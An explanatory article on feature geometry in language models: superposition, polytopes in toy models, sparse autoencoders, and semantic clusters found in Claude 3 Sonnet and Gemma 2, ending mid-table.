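# Semantic clusters and circles in the feature geometry of language models, and why the standard account of superposition does not predict them

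## Features, directions and the tools used to see their arrangement

The feature geometry of a language model is the arrangement, in its internal vector space, of the directions that represent properties of text, such as a topic, a language, a month or a person's name. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain neural networks in terms of understandable parts, have found two patterns in this arrangement. Related concepts sit close together in groups, and concepts that recur in a cycle, such as the months or the days of the week, lie in order around a circle. The best-known theory of how networks store many concepts in few dimensions predicts neither pattern. It comes from small artificial models, in which the directions spread apart into regular polytopes (such as triangles, pentagons and tetrahedra) and it doesn't matter which concept is at which corner.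 Comparing the theory with these findings requires a few definitions, some linear algebra and caution about the plots that provide much of the evidence.

### Activations and feature directions

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a list of numbers, which each layer updates. The list at a given layer is the activation vector h, a point in an m-dimensional activation space, where m is the length of the list. A single number in the list seldom has a clear meaning. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Interpretability researchers therefore look for meaning in directions, which can combine many neurons.

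A feature is a property of the input. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, define it as a function that assigns a number to every text: 1 if the text mentions December, say, and 0 if it does not. On this definition the feature exists whether or not any model represents it. What belongs to the model is the feature direction, the vector w along which the model writes the feature. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, gave the idea its current form. When several of d features are present, the activation is the sum of their directions, each multiplied by the value f of its feature:

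h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + f_d w_d

The linear representation hypothesis is that the activations of real models have roughly this form, for features that people can interpret. A familiar example comes from word embeddings (vectors for single words), where king − man + woman is close to queen.

That illustration is less reliable than its fame suggests. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) note in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that one well-known set of embeddings scored 75% on an early test of such analogies but under 30% on a larger one. They also separate a strong version of the hypothesis (every feature a network uses has a direction) from a weak one (some features do). Because one counterexample would refute the strong version and hardly anything could refute the weak one, they argue that a testable claim has to name the model, layer, feature and dataset. The choice of feature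 mattered, for example, in a model trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes, which are linear functions fitted to predict a property from the activations, distinguished black pieces from white with only 62–75% accuracy, but distinguished the current player's pieces from the opponent's with 99%.

The survey counts the circles of weekdays and months among the counterexamples to the strong version. Whether they are counterexamples depends on what "linear" means. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), a collection of informal research notes, Chris Olah splits the older definition into two claims. The first is that each feature is one-dimensional. The second is that features combine linearly, meaning that the vectors of two features add when both are present, and a feature's vector grows longer as the feature becomes more intense. A circle violates the first claim but can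 satisfy the second, which Olah considers deeper.

### Superposition and recovery

A space of m dimensions has room for at most m mutually perpendicular directions. If a model represents more features than that, some of their directions must overlap, and the usual name for this is superposition. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, define it by two conditions on a set of features:

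1. The direction of every feature in the set has a nonzero dot product with the direction of at least one other. (The dot product multiplies matching coordinates and adds the results; it is zero for perpendicular vectors.)
2. A single decoder, meaning a function from h back to the feature values, recovers every feature in the set to within a tolerance ε that the researcher fixes in advance.

The measure of recovery is R², which each feature has separately. Writing f̂ᵢ for the decoder's estimate of feature i,

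R²ᵢ = 1 − (mean of (fᵢ − f̂ᵢ)²) / (variance of fᵢ)

and the second condition requires R²ᵢ ≥ 1 − ε. A value of 1 means perfect recovery. A value of 0 means that the decoder does no better than guessing the feature's average every time.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) adopts the same definition and gives an example of what its first condition excludes. If two features lie along the axes of a plane, one per neuron, and both directions are rotated by 45 degrees, each neuron then responds to both features, but the directions are still perpendicular and no information is lost. Neurons that respond to more than one feature are therefore not enough on their own to prove superposition.

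Whether a feature meets the second condition can depend on which decoders the condition allows. Shi and colleagues consider the smallest case, two features in one dimension, with one written as +1 and the other as −1, so that h = f₁ − f₂. Each feature is present with probability p, independently of the other. One decoder applies a ReLU (a function that replaces negative numbers with zero) to h to recover the first feature and to −h to recover the second. It fails only when both features are present and cancel. Its R² is 1 − p/(1 − p), about 0.95 for p = 0.05, while the R² of the best linear decoder stays at 0.5 however rare the features become. A linear probe can therefore score poorly even when the feature is fully encoded.

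A good score shows that someone outside the model can read the feature, but not whether the model's later layers use it. To test that, as Lee and colleagues stress, researchers have to change the representation and observe the output.

### Signal and interference

The simplest way to read feature i is to take the dot product of h with the feature's own direction. Substituting the sum for h splits the result in two:

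wᵢ · h = |wᵢ|² fᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ (wᵢ · wⱼ) fⱼ

The first term is the signal. The second is the interference from every other active feature, in proportion to that feature's overlap with wᵢ.

Suppose a two-dimensional model represents "December" along (1, 0) and "Christmas" along (0.6, 0.8). Both vectors have length 1, and their dot product is 0.6.

| The text mentions | h | Readout of "December" | Readout of "Christmas" |
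|---|---|---|---|
| neither | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| December only | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.6 |
| Christmas only | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.6 | 1 |
| both | (1.6, 0.8) | 1.6 | 1.6 |

If each word appeared in one text out of ten, independently of the other, the mean squared error of either readout would be 0.36 × 0.1 = 0.036. The variance would be 0.09, so R² would be 1 − 0.036/0.09 = 0.6.

A better readout is the vector (1, −0.75), which recovers December exactly because its dot product is 1 with the December direction and 0 with the Christmas direction. Garg and colleagues use a similar example, with a "cat" and a "happy" feature, to show that a feature's representation vector, along which the model writes it, need not equal the probe vector used to read it. Accurate linear reading requires each probe to be nearly perpendicular to the other features' representation vectors, but those vectors may overlap heavily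 with one another. Exact recovery is possible here only because there are as many dimensions as features. With a third feature direction in the plane, no set of linear probes could separate all possible combinations of the three.

The figure of 0.6 also relied on the assumption that the two words occur independently, but in real text Christmas and December often appear together. When words tend to appear together, what one adds to the readout of the other is partly evidence that the other is present, not just noise. Whether interference is harmful therefore depends on the statistics of the text as well as on the angles between directions.

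### The Gram matrix and the covariance matrix

Let W be the matrix whose columns are the feature directions. The Gram matrix, WᵀW, contains the dot product of every pair of directions, with their squared lengths on the diagonal. In the example, the diagonal entries are both 1 and the other two are 0.6. Rotating the whole activation space changes the directions' coordinates but not the Gram matrix, which determines their arrangement up to rotation and reflection. Claims about clusters or circles of features are therefore claims about the entries of this matrix.

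The covariance matrix describes how the features vary together in the data, before any model represents them. Its entry for two features is the average product of their deviations from their means. For two words that each appear in a tenth of all texts, the entry is 0 if they appear independently and 0.09 if they always appear together.

The rank of this matrix is the number of independent ways in which the feature values vary. "The text is in French" and "the text is not in French" are two features, but their covariance matrix has rank 1 because the value of one determines the value of the other. Real vocabularies are not this simple, but Prieto and colleagues point out that the covariance of text is often nearly low-rank, meaning that a small number of dimensions approximates it well. If the rank is no greater than m, a suitable linear encoder and decoder can pass all d features through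 m dimensions without loss, even when d is much larger than m. Explaining the clusters and circles therefore largely means explaining how the covariance matrix of the text shapes the Gram matrix of the model.

### Sparse autoencoders

In a toy model the directions are weights that anyone can print out. In a real language model nobody knows them beforehand, or even knows the list of features, and researchers have to estimate both. Their usual instrument is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network trained on the activations of the first. As Bricken and colleagues set it up, the SAE approximates each activation vector x as

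x ≈ b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

where b is a constant vector. The encoder, a linear map followed by a ReLU, computes the values fᵢ(x), none of which can be negative. The decoder multiplies each value by a direction dᵢ of length 1 and adds up the results. Training minimises the squared error of the approximation plus a penalty on the sum of the values, which pushes most of them to zero on any given input. The columns of the decoder matrix are the directions dᵢ, and these are what a paper usually means by the feature directions of a language model. Bricken and colleagues trained such networks on 8 billion activation vectors from a layer of 512 neurons, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 directions, and studied one with 4,096 most closely.

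These directions are estimates. Shi and colleagues cite work from 2026 in which SAEs scored close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations, even though their directions had barely moved from their random starting values. They also note that an SAE can split one feature of the network into several dictionary entries. These entries would presumably point in similar directions, so a tight group in the dictionary may be partly a result of this splitting.

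### PCA and UMAP

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which a set of points varies most, then the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variation, and so on. Plotting the first two components projects the points onto a plane. This projection can shrink the distance between two points but never increase it, so points that look close together in the plot may be well separated in the dimensions it leaves out. Olah warns in the Anthropic notes against treating those dimensions as noise when the first few show a clean shape, since a model may need them to keep neighbouring points distinct.

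UMAP, the method behind most pictures of feature clusters, links each point to its nearest neighbours in a weighted graph, then optimises a low-dimensional layout until the layout's own graph matches the first as closely as possible (*Neural manifold analysis of brain circuit dynamics in health and disease*). *UMAP* (2018), the paper that introduced the method, acknowledges that it preserves neighbourhoods better than long distances and that its axes lack the clear interpretation of principal components. *Cluster and then Embed* (2025) cautions that the sizes of the clusters in a UMAP plot and the gaps between them need not correspond to anything in the original space. Getting the same picture from repeated runs does not guarantee that it is accurate. *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles* (2026) reports some datasets on which clusters change from run to run, and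 others on which the picture stays extremely stable while fitting noise.

Biologists use these plots constantly but disagree about how much useful information they preserve. Chari and Pachter (2023), in *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, argue that reducing hundreds or thousands of dimensions to two distorts the data so badly that the plots do more harm than good in exploratory work. Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024), in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, accept that the plots do not preserve distances but find that they still carry real information about which points are neighbours and which belong to the same class. The second position seems about right for feature directions, though the plots can also make clusters look more distinct than they are. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (2025) compares UMAP plots of a real dataset and an "impostor" whose points are almost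 equally far from one another, and the clusters look much the same in both. Nearly perpendicular directions are also almost equally far apart. Perpendicular vectors of length 1 are 1.41 apart, and an overlap of 0.1 reduces that only to 1.34. A UMAP plot with clear islands of related words is therefore good evidence that a feature's nearest neighbours resemble it in meaning, but the Gram matrix is needed to measure how strongly the directions overlap.

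### Arrangements of directions and arrangements of activations

Each point in a PCA or UMAP plot may stand for a feature, placed by its direction, or for an input, placed by the activation it produces. The two kinds of plot can look identical but mean different things. Suppose a model has twelve month features whose directions form a ring. The directions of neighbouring months overlap, and if a decoder can still recover the features, they are in superposition. Now suppose a model instead stores an angle by writing its cosine along one direction and its sine along a perpendicular one. The activations for different angles also form a circle, but there are only two feature directions, and because these are perpendicular, nothing is in superposition. Prieto and colleagues call the first case feature geometry and the second a feature manifold; the cosine and sine are value-coding features, since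 each encodes a number rather than the presence of a property.

The confusion is easy to make because when January is the only active feature in a text, the text's activation points along the January direction. In the first model, the activations of twelve such texts, one for each month, therefore trace the ring of directions. Prieto and colleagues propose checking whether the features occur together in the data, as a ring of overlapping directions would suggest. Olah suggests looking between the points. If a model places "midnight on Tuesday" between Tuesday and Wednesday, that is evidence for a continuous quantity rather than seven separate features.

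## How toy models arrive at regular polytopes

The standard account of superposition comes from a network with one matrix of weights and one list of biases. Elhage and colleagues trained it on artificial data, so they knew in advance what the features were and how often each occurred.

### The model and its loss

The input is a list of d feature values, f₁ to f_d. In each example a feature is 0 with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. Its probability of being active is therefore p = 1 − S. In the basic experiments the features are independent of one another and all have the same sparsity. The network processes the list in three steps:

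1. It multiplies the list by W, the m × d matrix of feature directions, with m smaller than d. This gives the activation vector h = Wf.
2. It multiplies h by the transpose of W, which gives the simple readout wᵢ · h for every feature.
3. It adds a bias bᵢ to each entry and applies a ReLU, which gives the reconstruction f̂ᵢ = ReLU(wᵢ · h + bᵢ).

Using the same matrix twice leaves no doubt about which direction belongs to which feature. Training adjusts W and b to minimise

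L = Σᵢ Iᵢ (fᵢ − f̂ᵢ)²

summed over the examples. The weight Iᵢ is the importance of feature i. It reflects the fact that some features matter more than others to a real task, as a detector of floppy ears would to a network that has to tell dog breeds apart.

For comparison, Elhage and colleagues trained a version without the ReLU. This linear network gives perpendicular directions to the m most important features and ignores the rest, however rare the features are. The ReLU network does the same when every feature is always active, but as features become rarer, it represents more of them by letting their directions overlap. In a network with 20 features and 5 dimensions, the less important features were the first to share dimensions, in antipodal pairs (two directions exactly opposite each other). At high sparsity, all the features shared dimensions. In a network with five features of varying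 importance and two dimensions, the features had two perpendicular directions when they were always active. At 80% sparsity, the four most important features formed two antipodal pairs, and at 90%, all five formed a pentagon.

### Why rare features can share a dimension

For the linear network, the loss has approximately the form

Σᵢ Iᵢ (1 − |wᵢ|²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ (wᵢ · wⱼ)²

The first sum falls as more features get a direction of length 1. The second penalizes interference, and because the dot product is squared, a negative overlap adds as much to the loss as a positive one of the same size. Given this trade-off, a linear network never lowers its loss by representing more than m features.

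The ReLU changes the second sum, and the change is easiest to see by sorting the inputs by how many features are active. For five features with p = 0.05, about 77% of inputs contain none, 20% contain exactly one and only 2% contain more. On an empty input the network makes an error only if some bias is positive. The inputs with one active feature therefore matter most. If that feature has the value 1, the loss summed over the possible choices of feature is

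Σᵢ Iᵢ (1 − ReLU(|wᵢ|² + bᵢ))² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ ReLU(wᵢ · wⱼ + bⱼ)²

If the bias is zero and wᵢ · wⱼ is negative, the readout of the absent feature j is below zero. The ReLU raises it to zero, which is the correct value, so negative interference causes no error in this case. A negative bias also prevents error from small positive overlaps, because it pushes the readout below zero.

Rarity alone would not produce this. In Shi and colleagues' example of an antipodal pair, where two features share one dimension, the linear decoder did badly however rare the features were, while the ReLU decoder failed only when both were present. With the ReLU, the pair has an expected squared error of 2p². If the network instead gives the dimension to one feature and always reads the other as 0, the error is p, so the pair is better whenever p is below 1/2. It is slightly fairer to let the network guess the other feature's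 average, which reduces the error to p(1 − p) and moves the crossover to p = 1/3.

Elhage and colleagues mapped this choice by training networks with two features and one dimension, while varying the sparsity of both features and the importance of the second. The networks either left out the second feature, used the dimension for it alone, or represented the two features in opposite directions, as an antipodal pair. The outcome changed abruptly, and in their calculations this happens where the loss curves of two solutions cross. In a comment published with the paper, Tom McGrath of DeepMind solved the case without biases exactly and found another solution. When both features are important and not very sparse, they can lie along nearly the same direction even though they are uncorrelated. In a second comment, Kshitij Sachan of Redwood Research reported that the map of outcomes is quite different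 with other activation functions.

### The pentagon with one active feature

A plane can hold four directions that are all at least 90 degrees apart, arranged as two antipodal pairs at right angles. With five directions, the gaps between neighbours average 72 degrees, so some positive interference is unavoidable. Equal spacing gives a regular pentagon, in which each unit direction has a dot product of cos 72° = 0.309 with its two neighbours and cos 144° = −0.809 with the other two.

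Suppose one feature is active with value 1. Without a bias, the ReLU removes the two negative readouts, but the neighbours' readouts are still 0.309 even though those features are absent. A bias of −0.309 removes these false positives but also reduces the active feature's readout to 0.691. Longer directions can make up for this reduction. If s is the squared length of each direction, the correct readouts require s + b = 1 for the active feature and 0.309s + b = 0 for its neighbours, which gives s = 1/(1 − 0.309) = 1.447 and b = −0.447.

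| Setting | Active feature | Each neighbour | Each of the other two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length 1, no bias | 1 | 0.309 | 0 |
| Length 1, bias −0.309 | 0.691 | 0 | 0 |
| Squared length 1.447, bias −0.447 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

As in the standard account, the geometry keeps positive overlaps small, and the bias and ReLU remove what remains. This correction recovers an active feature exactly only when its value is 1. A value of 0.5 comes out as 0.276, and anything below 0.309 comes out as 0. If two neighbours are active together, each also pushes the other's readout above its true value. Training has to balance these errors against false positives. The trained pentagons had directions off the unit circle, which Elhage and colleagues explain by a slight negative bias and longer vectors that compensate for it.

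The pentagon is regular only because its five features are equally important and equally frequent. When the researchers made one feature more frequent, the other four directions moved away from it, and when they made it rarer, the others moved closer. Once it was about 2.5 times rarer than the rest, the best solution had the other four features in two antipodal pairs and no direction for the rare one. Training often stopped at the worse of the two shapes, so the researchers trained each network several times and kept the result with the lowest loss.

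When features are identical and independent, swapping any two columns of W leaves the expected loss unchanged. A pentagon can therefore have a lower loss than other shapes, but its loss is the same whichever feature is at each corner.

### Fractions of a dimension

Larger networks produce several shapes at once. Elhage and colleagues trained networks with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, then divided the number of dimensions by the sum of the squared lengths of the feature directions. That sum is roughly the number of features represented, so the ratio measures dimensions per feature. The ratio fell as the features became rarer, but stayed close to 1/2 over a wide range of sparsity, where the features formed antipodal pairs.

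To look behind the average, they defined a dimensionality for each feature:

Dᵢ = |wᵢ|² / Σⱼ (ŵᵢ · wⱼ)²

Here ŵᵢ is wᵢ rescaled to length 1, and the sum includes feature i itself. The numerator measures how fully the network represents the feature, and the denominator measures how much all the features together project onto its direction. A feature with a dimension to itself scores 1. In an antipodal pair each feature scores 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2. In a pentagon the denominator is 1 + 2 × 0.309² + 2 × 0.809² = 2.5, so each feature scores 2/5. The scores of individual features clustered at a few such fractions, which correspond to definite shapes:

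| Shape | Features | Dimensions used | Dimensionality of each feature | Any positive overlaps? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 | no |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 | no |
| Antipodal pair | 2 | 1 | 1/2 | no |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 | yes |
| Square antiprism | 8 | 3 | 3/8 | yes |

The shapes without positive overlaps need no bias when only one feature is active. In the triangle, the dot product of any two feature directions is −1/2, and Shi and colleagues show that a ReLU alone recovers a single active feature exactly, whatever its value. But if all three features are equally active, they sum to zero, and no decoder could distinguish that from an input with no active features.

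In less regular shapes, features can have different scores. A triangular bipyramid has five corners in three dimensions. It consists of a triangle and an antipodal pair on a perpendicular axis, so the three features in the triangle had scores of 2/3 and the two in the pair had scores of 1/2, rather than 3/5 for all five. Features in perpendicular parts do not interfere with each other. Elhage and colleagues suggest that this may be why a network with 30 dimensions divides them among many small shapes, since having many features interfere at once could greatly increase the loss.

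Several of these shapes also solve the Thomson problem, which is to find the arrangement of electric charges on a sphere that minimises their energy. They do so because the network's loss can reduce to a similar energy. If the network represents a fixed number of equally important features with directions of length 1, and the biases are zero, the first sum in the loss is constant and the second is the energy of points on a sphere that repel one another. Unlike electric charges, these points do not repel one another when they are at least 90 degrees apart. Yet the network reproduces even the less obvious solutions. Eight features, like eight charges, form a square antiprism (a cube with one face twisted by 45 degrees) rather than a cube.

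### What the fractions imply about the shapes

Elhage and colleagues noticed that the features' dimensionalities tend to add up to the number of dimensions, m. According to Shi and colleagues, Scherlis and colleagues (2022) studied dimensionality under the name "capacity" and proved that its sum cannot exceed the rank of W, which is at most m. The features therefore share a limited total dimensionality.

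*Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) tests how much of the budget trained networks use. In 3,200 experiments with 1,024 features, between 16 and 512 dimensions and sparsities from 0 to 0.99, the total was close to m throughout. The paper then derives what would follow if the total were exactly m. Its main tool is the frame operator, F = WWᵀ, an m × m matrix that does not depend on the order of the features.

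The proof uses a second score for each feature, ℓᵢ = wᵢᵀF⁺wᵢ, where F⁺ is the pseudoinverse of F (its inverse on the subspace that the directions span). These scores add up to the rank of W. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, Dᵢ is at most ℓᵢ, and equals it only if F stretches wᵢ by some factor λ without turning it. If the dimensionalities also add up to the rank, every Dᵢ must equal its ℓᵢ, so F must stretch every feature direction without turning it.

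The features therefore fall into groups, one for each value of λ, and different groups occupy perpendicular subspaces. Within a group the directions form a tight frame, meaning that their squared projections onto any unit vector in the subspace sum to λ. For k directions of length 1 in r dimensions, λ = k/r and each feature has a dimensionality of r/k. The fractions in the table all have this form. Ivanov and colleagues illustrate the result with rock, paper and scissors as a triangle in a plane and heads and tails as an antipodal pair on a third axis. This is the triangular bipyramid again, with λ = 3/2 for the triangle and λ = 2 for the pair.

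Ivanov and colleagues call this a complete description of the geometries in the 2022 paper. That seems too strong, since a tight frame does not generally determine a shape. They acknowledge that a cube and a square antiprism have the same number of features and dimensions, and therefore the same fraction. Only simplexes (the pair, the triangle, the tetrahedron and their higher-dimensional relatives) are determined by these numbers alone. For the other shapes, they propose comparing the eigenspaces of each group's Gram matrix with those that a given symmetry would produce.

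Five unit directions in a plane can form a tight frame without forming a regular pentagon. For example, three directions at 120 degrees to one another plus two at right angles to each other form a tight frame in which every feature has a dimensionality of 2/5, as in the pentagon. In both arrangements the squared overlaps add up to 7.5, counting each pair twice, which is the minimum for five unit directions in a plane by a bound that Shi and colleagues give. Positive overlaps contribute only 0.95 of that total in the pentagon, but at least 2.2 in the alternative, however its two parts are rotated. Feature dimensionality does not reflect this difference because squaring the overlaps removes their sign. The ReLU treats positive and negative overlaps differently, so the choice between tight frames depends on the loss function.

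The trained networks also departed from the theorem at high sparsity, where the total fell slightly short of m and a few features spread over several of the subspaces. Ivanov and colleagues have confirmed only in toy models that networks use up the budget. The frame operator is the same for every ordering of the features, so it can describe the groups and their shapes but not which feature is at which corner.

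The geometry depends heavily on the loss, as work by Scherlis and colleagues shows in Shi and colleagues' description. Scherlis and colleagues had already found that a full budget implies tight frames in perpendicular blocks, but their model used a quadratic objective instead of the ReLU reconstruction. Its optimum sometimes contains one large block of overlapping features where the ReLU network would form many small polytopes. In the quadratic model, whether features share dimensions depends on their kurtosis, the average fourth power of a centred feature divided by the square of its variance. If the kurtosis is above 3, the value for a normal distribution, features of intermediate importance receive fractions of a dimension. Below 3, each feature receives a whole dimension or none. A feature that is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise has kurtosis 1/(p(1 − p)) − 3, which exceeds 3 when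 p is below about 0.21. Sparse features therefore share dimensions under both objectives, but sparsity and a shortage of dimensions are not enough to divide them into small polytopes.

### Correlated and anticorrelated features in the 2022 paper

Elhage and colleagues also tested features that were not independent. In some experiments they used correlated sets, whose features were always active or inactive together but took separate random values when active. In others they used anticorrelated sets, in which only one feature could be active at a time.

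Correlation undermines the argument for antipodal pairs. If two features always appear together, negative interference reduces the readout of a feature that is present, rather than falling on an absent feature, where the ReLU can remove it. With two correlated pairs in two dimensions, the trained networks placed the members of each pair at right angles. With two anticorrelated pairs, they placed the members of each pair opposite each other, which adds no error because the two are never active together. A square is a good arrangement in both cases, so the 2022 paper already contains examples in which the statistics of the data determine which feature goes at which corner.

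With three correlated pairs in two dimensions, there is no room for every pair to be perpendicular. The networks arranged the six features in a hexagon with partners side by side. Elhage and colleagues report that the networks would not use this shape for six independent features. They conclude that networks put correlated features in perpendicular directions if possible, and otherwise as close together as possible, since positive interference between them is better than negative. They base this order of preference on a handful of small experiments and do not derive it. In a larger network, with two sets of ten correlated features in ten dimensions, the directions within each set were nearly perpendicular, although the network as a whole was in superposition.

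The researchers also found that correlated features can merge. When the network has capacity for only one of two correlated features a and b, it represents their first principal component, (a + b)/√2, and loses the difference between them. In the experiment with three pairs, this depended on how often the features were active:

| Probability that a pair is active | Result |
|---|---|
| up to about 0.05 | hexagon, all six features separate |
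| about 0.05 to 0.15 | one pair merged |
| about 0.15 to 0.2 | two pairs merged |
| about 0.25 to 0.5 | all three pairs merged |
| above about 0.5 | solution close to PCA |

Elhage and colleagues concluded that PCA and superposition are complementary strategies. PCA works better as features become more correlated, and superposition works better as they become sparser. Both could also appear in a single training run. With two correlated sets of three features in three dimensions, the network first learned a linear solution like that of PCA and then moved to a nonlinear one. The features often ended up at the corners of an octahedron, with opposite corners belonging to different sets.

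The way the data were generated limits what these experiments can show about PCA. The two members of a pair take separate random values when active, so for rare features their correlation is only about 0.75, and their difference has about one seventh the variance of their sum. Prieto and colleagues observe that every principal component of such data carries significant variance, so dropping some makes the members of a pair indistinguishable. The experiments did not include data in which many features vary together along a few shared dimensions, where PCA could reduce the number of dimensions and still keep the features distinguishable.

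Elhage and colleagues were cautious about the polytopes, writing that some of the structure seemed "too elegant to be true" and that there was a good chance it was at least partly peculiar to their toy model. They expected superposition itself to carry over to real networks, but were much less certain that the results on geometry and training dynamics would. Within the toy model, the basic findings are solid. Sachan and, separately, Jeffrey Wu and Dan Mossing of OpenAI reproduced the experiments on uniform features with their own code, though neither comment mentions the experiments on correlated features. For superposition among features that differ in importance or frequency, or that depend on one another, Elhage and colleagues listed striking phenomena but said that a comprehensive theory was far off. They thought that superposition in real networks was almost certainly of this kind.

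## Semantic clusters in real language models

Elhage and colleagues were right to doubt that the regular shapes in their toy models would carry over to real networks. Bricken and colleagues began their 2023 work with the toy models' evenly spread geometry, which they called the isotropic superposition model. They came to believe this model lacked something crucial, because the features they extracted formed clusters with related meanings. Prieto and colleagues call this arrangement anisotropic superposition. The feature directions still overlap, but they are concentrated in some parts of the space.

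### Feature splitting in a one-layer model

The 2023 model was a transformer with a single layer, trained on 100 billion tokens of the Pile, a public collection of text. Bricken and colleagues used SAEs of several sizes to compare coarse dictionaries with fine ones. For example, the dictionary with 512 directions had one feature for text in base64, an encoding that writes binary data as letters, digits and a few symbols. The dictionary with 4,096 directions had three such features, and the one with 16,384 had many more. The researchers call this feature splitting.

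Of the three base64 features in the middle dictionary, one responds mainly to letters and another to digits. Both make roughly the same tokens more likely to come next, but the digit feature raises the probability of further digits much less. This is probably because the tokenizer would have merged two neighbouring digits into one token, so a digit standing alone is never followed by another. The researchers could not interpret the third feature until they decoded the strings it responded to and found ordinary text.

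Features also split by subject matter. In the coarsest dictionary, one feature responds to "the" in mathematical prose and makes general mathematical words such as "denominator" and "theorem" more likely. A finer dictionary has one feature for "the" in machine learning, which makes "dataset" and "classifier" more likely, and another for "the" in gravitation and field theory, which does the same for "Lagrangian" and "spacetime". One of the larger dictionaries has over a hundred features that respond primarily to "the" in different contexts. Features can also merge from one level to the next, so the refinements do not form a neat tree.

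Bricken and colleagues plotted the directions from all three dictionaries together using UMAP. The base64 features formed a tight cluster, as did those for Arabic script and for many other specific contexts. UMAP can make clusters look more distinct than they are, but the evidence for the base64 cluster does not depend on the plot. The researchers report in an appendix that the three base64 features have similar directions. They also report that the encoder vectors that detect these features point further apart, which reduces false readings, as the vector (1, −0.75) did for "December" in the earlier example with "Christmas".

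They offer two explanations for the clusters: related features may tend to be active together, or they may have similar effects on the model's output. They suspect that similar effects matter more. The letter and digit features for base64 are consistent with this, because they seldom respond to the same token but predict nearly the same continuations. In the toy models, two features that never occurred together ended up opposite each other, so the base64 features would have been pushed apart if only co-occurrence mattered.

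However, directions can have similar effects without being similar. In this model, a matrix converts the activity of 512 neurons into 128 numbers before it can affect the output. The matrix sends at least 384 dimensions of the neuron space to zero, so two directions that differ only in those dimensions have the same effect. Shared predictions can therefore explain why related directions agree in the remaining dimensions, but a small angle in the full space needs a further cause, such as shared input.

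Bricken and colleagues conjecture that the model has an ideal set of very specific features, often in tight clusters, and that a small dictionary merges the features in each cluster into one direction. A dictionary with too few entries would then describe the model coarsely but not incorrectly. They assume that the clusters are part of the model.

### Neighbourhoods in Claude 3 Sonnet

Findings from a one-layer model are a poor guide to commercial models. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released that March. They trained three SAEs, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, on activations from halfway through the network. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance. In a sample of 10 million tokens, about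 2% of the features in the smallest SAE were never active, compared with 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest, so the largest had about 12 million working features.

The grouping persisted at this scale. *The Geometry of Concepts* (Li, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) describes both Anthropic studies as finding "neighborhoods" of related features in UMAP plots, in contrast to the nearly perpendicular geometry of the toy model. The Claude dictionaries also contain broad and narrow features for the same subject. A feature in the smallest dictionary responds to popular tourist attractions, such as the Eiffel Tower, the Sistine Chapel and the Golden Gate Bridge. One in the largest responds most strongly to the Golden Gate Bridge, and more weakly to similar bridges and other monuments. This looks like the splitting seen in the one-layer model, though a single pair of features is only an illustration.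 The Golden Gate feature also responds to pictures of the bridge, even though the SAE was trained only on text, so shared spelling is unlikely to be the only reason such features resemble one another.

### Three scales of structure in Gemma 2

Li and colleagues wanted to measure feature geometry rather than visualize it. They studied Gemma-2-2b, a small open model from Google, using existing public SAEs, and looked for structure at three scales.

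At the smallest scale, they searched for parallelograms like the one formed by man, woman, king and queen. They computed the difference between every pair of vectors and grouped similar differences, expecting each group to represent one relation, such as country to capital. For SAE directions, the search at first found mostly noise. They then examined the model's own activations in its earliest layer, using word pairs with known relations, and the parallelograms were poor there too. One reason was that the differences varied most along a direction that tracked word length, which has nothing to do with meaning. "Switzerland" is much longer than "Austria", "Vienna" or "Bern", which distorted the parallelogram that the two countries and their capitals should have formed.

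Li and colleagues removed such distractions with linear discriminant analysis, which finds the directions in which labelled groups differ most relative to the spread within each group. This made the groups much tighter, but the result is weaker evidence than it looks because the method uses the labels to find a projection that separates the groups. It shows that the activations contain directions for these relations, but the clean parallelograms are a property of the chosen projection and are hard to find in the full space.

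The evidence at the middle scale is stronger. Here the researchers asked whether features that occur in the same documents also have similar directions. They used an SAE with about 16,000 features from layer 12, in which 41 features were active on an average token. They ran 50,000 documents from the Pile through the model, divided the text into blocks of 256 tokens and recorded which features were active in each block. For every pair of features they then calculated a measure of co-occurrence. The most successful was the phi coefficient, which is the ordinary correlation between two yes-or-no variables:

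φ = (m₁₁m₀₀ − m₁₀m₀₁) / √(n₁(N − n₁)n₂(N − n₂))

Here m₁₁ is the number of blocks in which both features are active, m₀₀ the number in which neither is, and m₁₀ and m₀₁ the numbers in which only one is. The first feature is active in n₁ blocks and the second in n₂, out of N blocks in total. If each feature is active in 10% of blocks and the two are independent, both will be active in 1% of blocks, and φ will be 0. If both are active in 5% of blocks instead, φ is 0.44.

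The choice of measure matters because features are rarely active. Li and colleagues also tried the simple matching coefficient, which is the share of blocks in which two features are both active or both inactive. Two unrelated features that are each active in 1% of blocks score 0.98, which leaves little room for related features to score higher.

An algorithm that used only these scores, not the features' directions, divided the features into groups that Li and colleagues call lobes, after the lobes of the brain. With two lobes, one was active mainly on code and mathematics and the other on English prose. With three, the English lobe split roughly into one for short messages and dialogue and one for scientific papers. Li and colleagues found the code and mathematics lobe with all five measures of co-occurrence they tried.

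The researchers then compared the lobes with the geometry in two ways:

| Test | Comparison | Distance from chance |
|---|---|---|
| Group the features again by the angles between their directions, and measure how well the two groupings agree | The same groupings with the labels shuffled | 954 standard deviations |
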